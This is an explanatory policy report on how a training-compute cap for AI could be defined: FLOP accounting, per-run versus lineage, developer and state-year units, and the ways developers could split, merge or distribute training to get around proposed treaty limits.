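# What a Training-Compute Cap Should Attach To: A Run, a Model's Lineage, a Developer or a State's Yearly Total

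## What is a training-compute cap, and why does it need a unit?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids using more than a stated number of computing operations to train AI. No country has one. The most detailed versions are in draft treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Interest in limits of this general kind grew in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (discussed in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

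Anyone who writes such a rule has to choose a number and a unit, which is the thing whose operations get added up. The unit could be one training run, a model together with the earlier models behind it, everything a developer trains, or everything that happens under a state's jurisdiction in a year. This choice matters at least as much as the number. A limit of 10^25 operations would constrain the makers of the largest models if it applied to each run, but it would stop nearly all AI training in the United States if it applied to the whole country for a year.

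### Counting the operations

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it (also called weights), until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), whereas training compute is a total, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. This assumes the chip always runs at its full rated speed, which doesn't happen in real training runs.

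There are two standard ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

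The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, which is below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 26 days (2.25 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 2.25 × 10^6 × 0.4, which is again 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

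Those two examples agree because of the inputs used. Real estimates will differ somewhat, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a sign of misreporting. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for its AI law describe both approaches. They also require developers to keep records of how they made their estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

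Both formulas have weaknesses. Many current models use only part of their parameters on any one token, so the first formula must count only the active parameters. It also omits the compute a model uses to generate text during training that it then learns from. The chip time a FLOP takes also varies, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers usually runs about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, puts the ratio at 4.4 for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

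### Why anyone would cap compute

Much of the appeal of a compute cap is that a developer can work out a model's training compute from its plans, whereas a regulator can test the model's abilities only once it exists. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know that a model will pass a given compute figure one to three weeks before the main training begins. A government could therefore, in principle, stop a run before it started.

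Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and the companies that rent them out can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. Finally, compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its errors in predicting text. Developers have acted on these laws, and training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

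### Caps and thresholds

Existing laws use compute to set regulatory thresholds, which attach duties to training above a certain amount, whereas a cap would forbid it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties at 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. Heim and Koessler argue that such a crude measure is best used this way, as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, the results of which determine what happens next.

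This difference makes counting errors more serious under a cap. If a developer undercounts and slips below a threshold, the regulator learns about the model late or from someone else. That is bad but often fixable, and the EU can classify a model as a systemic risk even when it falls below 10^25. Under a cap, the count determines whether the training is lawful, with no examination to follow, and a correction a year later cannot undo the training or recall copies of the weights. Developers also have more reason to get under a cap, because it gives them a model their rivals may not build, while getting under a threshold only saves them some testing and paperwork. Even when considering only thresholds, Erben and colleagues worry that each definition of countable compute gives developers a reason to design around it.

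This is a problem for anyone drafting a cap, because most of the accounting rules they could borrow were written for thresholds. One example is Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation that regulators count only pre-training, not post-training. Pre-training is the first large-scale training of a model, usually on a huge body of text. Post-training is any later training of the same weights, for instance to make the model follow instructions or reason through hard problems. Heim and Koessler argued that the scaling laws described pre-training, and that later training usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model many times, which makes repeated measurement a nuisance.

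Leaving out post-training compute was sensible for a filter in 2024, but it quickly became outdated. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 20% of its compute in post-training. Writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A cap that ignored post-training would leave the fastest-growing part of training unlimited. The EU's law is broader, since its preamble also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, though exactly what counts remains contested.

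### Four things a cap could attach to

Suppose a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the model into an assistant that can reason through problems. It also uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, including small trial models, tests of different data and failed runs. Large developers often use more compute on research than on the final run. Suppose also that the law sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

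If the cap applies to each training run, the company complies. Pre-training came to 9 × 10^24 and fine-tuning to 2 × 10^24, both under the limit, and each experiment was smaller still. A per-run cap is aimed at the danger that someone builds one very capable model in one very large effort. Its effect depends heavily on how the end of a run is defined. If a pause ends a run, a company can stop at 9 × 10^24, resume training the same weights a month later, and keep every run legal while the model's total training compute keeps growing.

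A cap on lineage limits the combined training compute of a model and all its ancestors, meaning the earlier models whose compute the rule attributes to it. The assistant inherits the base model's weights, so its total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the limit. The cap still targets a single dangerous model, but a company can no longer stay under the limit by building that model in stages. If the company had started from another firm's published model, the compute used to train that model would count too. The experiments don't count as long as none of their weights end up in the assistant.

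If the cap attaches to the developer, all of its compute counts. The total is then 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly two thirds of it from experiments. This unit fits a concern about the overall pace of development, including the research that makes the next model better. A sensible limit would need to be higher than a per-run cap and cover a set period, since otherwise any company that lasted long enough would exhaust its allowance. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting a share instead of a total. They would hold the part of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities to a level such as 15%, with auditors checking. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. However, a cap on the developer's total wouldn't stop the company from putting the whole allowance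 into one enormous model.

A state-year cap limits the total training compute used under one government's jurisdiction between January and December. Ten companies like this one would bring the total to 3.1 × 10^26. The aim is again to control pace, now for a whole country, and the unit suits a treaty because states sign treaties. Lifland and colleagues define pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which is close to this purpose. The government would have to decide who gets to use how much of the national total, and how to count a run that crosses New Year or a domestic company's training on chips rented abroad.

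### How well compute tracks capability now

All four units rely on FLOP being a reasonable stand-in for what a model can do, though the link was never exact. Across hundreds of language models, more compute goes with lower prediction error, but particular skills are much harder to forecast. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

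Post-training has since loosened the link further. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning counterpart, o1-high, scored 77% after extra training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That fraction is an estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures, and o1-high also spent longer reasoning about each question. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

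Another factor is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as reducing the training compute needed for the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Estimates of its speed vary widely. An older figure, for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, is about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, estimates 16- to 60-fold for models of 2023 to 2025. That range includes post-training and measures the fall in compute needed to reach a level someone has already reached, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The spread still matters for a cap, because at threefold a year the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten in about two years.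 At sixfold the same fall takes about 15 months, and at sixtyfold less than seven.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

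Nesov suspects that the strongest Claude models used more than 10^26 FLOPs, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most of this year's models used less. Even so, a cap at that level would have missed models that moved the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about thresholds, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Erben and colleagues had recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would catch more models than regulators could examine. Anyone setting a cap would face the same disagreement, with more at stake.

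Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his point about algorithms, because developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require chips. This affects the choice of unit because a per-run or lineage cap doesn't limit those experiments, and each improvement they produce lets the developer build a stronger model within the same cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise a related concern that under limits on pre-training performance, unused algorithmic progress accumulates, and someone could steal it or the developer could exploit it once the limit loosens. A cap on the developer or the state would also limit the experiments, though it would slow progress only to the extent that researchers could not find the same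 improvements with fewer experiments.

With the same algorithms and data, more compute still generally makes an individual model better. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most.

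## What does a cap on each training run restrict?

A per-run cap limits the size of each training run and leaves the developer free to do as many smaller ones as it likes.

The most developed proposal for a per-run cap is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI. Limits on training runs are the core of the plan, alongside controls on chips and research. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same limits.

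### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other learning methods. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers) all count, as do large hyperparameter searches that update parameters. The definition doesn't depend on where the chips are or who owns them, and it includes no test for when a run begins and ends.

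Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight. Above that, a government must report each run in its territory to the coalition's technical body before the run starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors at the facility representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

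The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body can make exceptions for things like self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to prevent large modifications of existing models. Developers must count their operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format they actually used, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise numbers doesn't shrink the count.

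These limits are far below what leading developers use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

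MIRI set its limit low, at 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount. MIRI still calls this a gamble that 10^24 FLOP won't be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty takes effect.

### What the other drafts limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four specify a strict limit on FLOP, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. These four proposals don't all limit the same thing, so the thousandfold range can't be read simply as disagreement about how much training is safe.

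One of the 10^27 figures is from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others. Miotti's earlier treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is much stricter. It sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP and requires regulation from 10^21. The ban applies to AI systems, so states would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the limit. A company that built such a system through several small runs would still possess it, which makes splitting the work much less useful. But the ban would also reach people who only hold or use a large model that someone else trained years ago.

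Miotti's text also has gaps. It refers to the compute "required to develop" a system, which could mean either the compute the developer used or the minimum anyone would need. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion for the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Under a literal reading, much of the training the text is meant to stop might not count.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting training runs above a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list its strict limit as 10^25, but the paper mentions that number only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. The paper is better evidence of support for a per-run cap than for that particular number.

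Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the broadest definition of a model's training compute, which includes data preparation, fine-tuning and any other computation in the model's causal history. A limit of 10^27 FLOP on that total is closer to a lineage cap than to a per-run cap.

| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | What the limit attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
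| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | A training run |
| Miotti's treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | An AI system, including its possession and use |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | None given | A training run |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Total training compute, in Koopmanschap and Barten's classification |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | A model's training compute, including the computations behind it |

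### Why attach the cap to a run?

A developer can estimate a run's compute from its plans, so it can declare the run in advance. Inspectors can then judge that specific proposal, and refuse it if necessary, before the developer has spent much on it.

Inspectors can also stop a run partway through, since the count rises as the chips work. How much time they have depends on the size of the cluster. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100-equivalents take about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 take 28 hours and 100,000 take less than three hours. At the largest data centres, an inspector who learns of a run the next morning is too late to stop it. Stopping it midway requires someone on site from the start, or chips that cut off automatically. Al Ramiah and colleagues include tamper-proof FLOP caps in hardware among their proposed tools, though they concede that not all such mechanisms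 are ready to deploy.

Finally, an inspector can enforce a per-run cap without knowing the model's history. If a company starts from downloaded weights, the inspector can ignore the compute used to train them and check only the new run. This makes inspection much easier, because many developers don't publish their training compute and outsiders often estimate it incorrectly, as they did for Anthropic's Claude models.

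Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. But a developer can pause a training run just below the cap and finish it later, which is impossible with a nuclear explosion.

### Where does one run end and the next begin?

Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and has no other rules. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, saves it and declares the run finished. A few months later it loads the same weights and trains them with another 9 × 10^23. After five such runs, none of which broke the cap, the total is 4.5 × 10^24, slightly more than the roughly 4 × 10^24 that went into DeepSeek's R1. If the developer saved the full state of the training process each time, the model should be about as good as one from a single uninterrupted run.

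To prevent this, the treaty has to specify what makes two jobs part of the same run.

The most natural rule is to count jobs that share weights as one run, since the second job continues to improve what the first produced. But under this rule, whenever a company fine-tunes a published model, even a small firm's weekend of work belongs to the same run as the original developer's months of pre-training. The per-run cap then becomes a lineage cap, and inspectors need the model's training history after all.

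Shared chips are easier to check, but they're a poor guide to whether computation went into the same model. One cluster may train many unrelated models in a month, and a developer can move a single model between clusters.

Defining a run by continuity in time has a different problem. Large runs stop and restart for ordinary reasons, such as hardware failures, so a treaty can't treat every interruption as the end of a run. It could say that a gap of more than 30 days ends one, but a developer could then pause for 31 days and count any further training as a new run.

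A common plan comes closest to what people mean by evasion, because a developer that intended from the start to use 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and split the work into five pieces has effectively conducted one run. But inspectors would need evidence of that intention, and sometimes the developer won't have had it. A developer may finish a model, see that it's still improving and only then decide to continue.

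The MIRI draft contains no clause that adds successive runs together. Some of its wording suggests that a pause doesn't end a run. The technical body can pause a run until it is safe to proceed, and a government that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and can let it resume only with approval. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, another version of the same article, also requires approval before a halted run resumes. In each case the training before and after the interruption counts as one run. It would be strange if training resumed after a voluntary pause counted as a new run, but the text doesn't rule that out.

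The draft's definition of post-training also makes splitting slower. It covers any run after a model's pre-training, so the later runs in the example would arguably fall under the 10^23 limit. At 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, the developer would need 40 later runs instead of four. But according to the commentary, this limit is meant for models older than the treaty, and a developer could argue that its second run was more pre-training.

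MIRI's better defence is the approval requirement. Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, and they see the code before the run starts. Code that begins by loading existing weights would normally show that the run continues earlier training, and the technical body can demand further documents. An inspector who saw that a run was the fourth stage of training the same model could refuse it.

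This is a good answer to splitting in large pieces, although it depends on the inspectors' judgement. The draft sets no total at which they must refuse, and it doesn't require governments to report the compute behind the starting weights. Inspectors who wanted to stop a chain would have to work out that total themselves, and a developer could fairly ask which rule it had broken. American and Chinese inspectors could also use this discretion to block the other country's lawful runs.

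Runs below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't need approval, so a developer could reach a total of 10^24 FLOP in 112 runs of 9 × 10^21 each. On 16 H100s, the most the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, this would take about two years. MIRI says that would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. On 1,000 H100-equivalents, each run would take two and a half hours and all 112 would take 12 days. A cluster of that size would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would probably notice the chips training almost continuously. But the draft also exempts runs this small from oversight, so the treaty would have to specify which provision prevails.

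### Rules for adding runs together

A written aggregation rule would settle most of these disputes. Several rules are possible, and they give very different answers. For example, the five runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP might each last a month and start five months apart.

| Rule | What it adds together | Count at the end of the fifth run | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | Whatever the developer declares as one run | 9 × 10^23 | Declare five runs |
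| Same weights within 12 months | All training of those weights in the past year | 2.7 × 10^24 | Wait longer between runs |
| Same weights, no time limit | All training of those weights, by anyone | 4.5 × 10^24 | Hide or misstate where the weights came from |
| Common plan | Runs that inspectors can show were one project | 4.5 × 10^24 if they succeed, otherwise 9 × 10^23 | Leave no evidence of a plan |
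| Metered allowance | All training by one licence holder | Depends on its other training | Spread the work over several companies |

The metered allowance is based on an idea in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which describes chips that perform only a licensed amount of training before they need new permission. With such a meter, it wouldn't matter where one run ended and the next began. But the meter would count everything the licence holder trains, so it would in effect cap the developer.

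A time window looks like the best compromise for a rule that still applies to runs. It would catch a developer who briefly pauses a run and then restarts it, and inspectors would not have to trace a model back for years. But the cap would then limit how fast a model's training compute grows and would not limit the total. With a 12-month window, a developer could train the same weights with almost 10^24 FLOP every year, indefinitely.

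The right length for the window depends on how long developers are willing to train one model. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the largest models to reach that limit around 2027.

The reason is that a developer who starts early gets more chip time but has to work with older algorithms and hardware. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date and starts T years before it. Its chip time is proportional to T. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, starting T years early also costs it a factor of e^(gT). It therefore wants the largest possible value of

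T × e^(−gT)

which occurs at T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central figures are threefold annual progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in the computing power a dollar buys. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and T comes to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. Its uncertainty range runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the same formula gives less than six months.

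In today's market, a 12-month window would probably cover most runs that a competitive developer would want to split. It would be much weaker under the treaty MIRI proposes, because that treaty would also restrict research on algorithms and chips. If algorithms stopped improving and chips continued at the same pace, the formula would give 3.3 years. If both stopped, this reason to finish a run would disappear, and a developer could add a little compute to the same weights every year without falling behind competitors. A treaty that freezes research would therefore need a very long window, or no time limit on the compute it counts.

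Limits on computing speed would help here. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* would also ban computing above 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^27 operations. In nine months it could perform at most 2.4 × 10^26, no matter how the developer divided the work into runs.

### Training across many sites

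A developer can also divide a run between data centres. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that this could make large runs hard for governments to see. He was discussing proposed US rules under which data centres would check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a large model. A customer could avoid the check by dividing the training into three or four parts and staying below the threshold at each site.

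That is a serious problem for a rule that measures each facility. A per-run cap avoids it on paper, because under MIRI's definition ten data centres that jointly adjust one model's parameters are conducting one run, and their FLOP are added together. It is hard, though, to find out that the sites are connected.

Ball had doubts about how far the technique could go. The sites have to keep billions of changing numbers synchronised, and the speed of light in fibre-optic cable limits how fast they can do it. It was also unclear whether training could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Still, he expected progress, because almost everyone in the field would benefit. Large companies could combine facilities and ease the strain on local power grids, universities could pool their chips, and Chinese developers could get more out of their limited supply. Epoch AI also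 thinks developers who can't usefully train for longer may spread their runs over more clusters.

The cap is hardest to enforce at small sites. One set of 16 H100s needs 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but ten sets working together with no loss of efficiency would need 73. The ten sets would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster wherever they are, and limits a cluster's total memory as well as its speed. It also restricts research on decentralised training and on methods designed to evade the compute limits. These provisions would make the ten sets illegal, but would not make them easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the size of one set.

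When sites hardly communicate, it also becomes unclear what counts as one run. A developer could send copies of a model to five sites, train each copy on different data with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and then average the weights. It's uncertain how well this would work for the largest models. But until the weights were averaged, there would be five models and five legal runs. The averaging takes almost no compute and arguably isn't training. To count the result as 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a regulator would have to add up the compute behind every set of weights that went into it.

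## How is compute added up across a model and its ancestors?

A lineage cap counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors as well as the model itself, so developers can't get around it by chaining runs, as they could with a per-run cap. Under a lineage cap of 10^24 FLOP, a second run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the same weights would be illegal, however long the developer waited before starting it. The cap also applies when a developer trains copies at separate sites and averages them, because the resulting model descends from every copy.

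Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warn in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that developers could use chained training to stay below regulatory thresholds too. They found that the 2023 US executive order left this loophole open because it didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted.

For a simple chain, the developer only has to add up the stages. It gets harder when models branch and recombine.

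### The family graph

A model's history can be drawn as a family graph. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every model that a developer made from it. Each point carries only the compute of its own training stage, so a fine-tuned model's point carries the fine-tuning and its base model's point carries the pre-training. A model's ancestors are all the points from which the arrows lead to it. The lineage total is then

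L(m) = c(m) + Σ c(a)

where c(m) is the compute of the model's own stage and the sum runs over every distinct ancestor a.

The word "distinct" matters once branches rejoin. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23. The developer then copies the model and trains the two copies, or forks, separately. One gets another 1 × 10^23 on computer code and the other 2 × 10^23 on medical text, which brings their totals to 7 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23. The developer then merges the forks by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. There are at least three ways to count the merged model's compute.

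| Rule | Calculation (in units of 10^23) | Total (FLOP) | Left under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two forks' totals | 7 + 8 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Nothing, as it is 5 × 10^23 over |
| Count every model once | 6 + 1 + 2 | 9 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Take the larger fork | 6 + 2 | 8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |

Adding the forks' totals counts the base model twice, and the extra 6 × 10^23 operations, which nobody performed, make the merged model illegal. The error grows if the developer keeps splitting and merging, because this method counts the base once for every path through the graph. After ten rounds of splitting in two and merging again, it would count the base 1,024 times. It would also overcount ordinary training, because developers often average several checkpoints from one run. For a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, adding up the totals of the last ten checkpoints could give nearly 9 × 10^24.

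Counting every model once avoids this. It also keeps two forks of the same model from using up each other's allowance, because neither is an ancestor of the other. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A lineage cap limits each of those versions separately and doesn't limit the family's total compute.

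### What makes an earlier model an ancestor?

The formula doesn't settle which earlier computations belong in the graph. Inherited weights are the clearest link, but some definitions go much further.

The broadest counting rules follow cause and effect. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) starts from a model's output and includes every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. A computation is left out only if there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. The model's training compute is the total of the included computations. Each is counted once, even if it contributed through a base shared by several ancestors, so the merged model in the example comes to 9 × 10^23.

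Aguirre traces the graph back through AI-generated inputs until he reaches an input that a human significantly changed, but he doesn't define "significantly". The definition hardly matters for inherited weights, since nobody edits billions of numbers by hand. But when people have corrected training data that an AI model wrote, it could determine whether a very large model's compute is included in the total.

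Another proposal would count all the computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. The count would include base models, models that generated some of the training data, and whatever went into those models. A developer that starts training from random weights and uses only data that provably existed before that date doesn't have to trace anything further. A date is easier to apply than a judgement about human changes. But the exemption becomes less useful every year, because developers want newer text, and most newer text carries no record of what produced it.

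The same proposal weights operations by their precision. Its suggested figures, which are negotiable, count an 8-bit multiplication as 1 standard FLOP and a 16-bit one as 1.2. If the developer in the example used 16-bit arithmetic throughout and the weighting applied to every operation, the merged model's total would rise from 9 × 10^23 to 1.08 × 10^24, above the cap. A regulator therefore has to set one definition of a FLOP for all ancestors, including those that other companies trained years earlier, before adding up their compute.

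Erben and colleagues use a much narrower rule, counting only computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In unclear cases, computation counts if it updates those parameters itself, or if it creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on the model's current state.

The question about inputs is there because producing a training example can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts because its results reflected how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

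The same reasoning applies to current language models. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, lists 32 chips that ran separate judge models to score answers during each reinforcement learning stage of its smaller model. This scoring would count under the test because it depends on answers from the model being trained.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about a particular one. They base the 20% on measurement error. Their hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two therefore differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which they round up to 20%.

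Letting developers leave out up to 20% of total compute is reasonable for a threshold that only has to sort models by order of magnitude. Under a cap, though, a developer with a recorded total of 10^24 could actually have used 1.25 × 10^24. The gap could grow if the allowance reset with each version. A developer at 8 × 10^23 could add a stage that made up 19% of the new total, leave it out as minor and do the same for each later version. After five versions, the true total would be 2.3 × 10^24, while the recorded total would still be 8 × 10^23. A lineage cap would have to apply the 20% allowance once, to the whole history.

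The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fall between these extremes. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, explicitly including the compute behind any weights they merged, averaged or used as a starting point. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's count is therefore the closest existing thing to a lineage total with legal consequences.

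Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The lineage total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for extra duties. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so neither company would owe those duties. A cap would have to close this gap by making whoever pushes the total over the limit responsible, however small its contribution.

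### Merged models and mixtures

For a merged model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the compute used separately for each fork, which gives 9 × 10^23 in the example. They concede that this total overstates the benefit of merging, because capability doesn't grow in proportion to the compute counted. A cap that uses this count will therefore sometimes forbid a merged model that is weaker than a model legally trained in a single run.

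Erben and colleagues recommend a different rule for some models that a developer assembles from existing ones. A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can build one by using existing models as the experts, in which case the rule would count only the largest constituent's compute. If ten models each took 10^25 FLOP, the mixture would count as 10^25 instead of 10^26. A mixture of the two forks in the example would count as 8 × 10^23, before any further training.

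Part of their reasoning is an analogy with ensembles, in which several models work on a question and the system chooses among them or among their answers. They think an ensemble makes better use of existing abilities without creating new ones, so they don't add its members' compute together. The analogy looks weak to the extent that a developer trains the mixture further to make its parts work together, because the result is then a single model with new weights. A mixture can also keep all of its constituents' parameters, whereas merging by averaging reduces two sets to one, so if either method deserves the lower count, it is merging.

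The rule also conflicts with their advice on models that handle both text and images. That advice is to add up the compute of every component if a developer trains the components separately and combines them afterwards. It is hard to see why a developer should add together the compute of a text model and an image model but not that of two text models.

Their other reason is practical. They acknowledge that a developer could hide FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence that this would become a common way round thresholds, and regulators could change the rule if it did. This is less reassuring for a cap, because developers would have more to gain from getting round it. Suppose a developer makes 20 forks of the base model and trains each with another 4 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing each fork's total to 10^24. A mixture of all 20 would still count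 as 10^24 under the largest-constituent rule. Counting the base model and each fork's additional training once gives 8.6 × 10^24. The largest-constituent rule limits the length of each chain of training but not the number of chains a developer can run in parallel.

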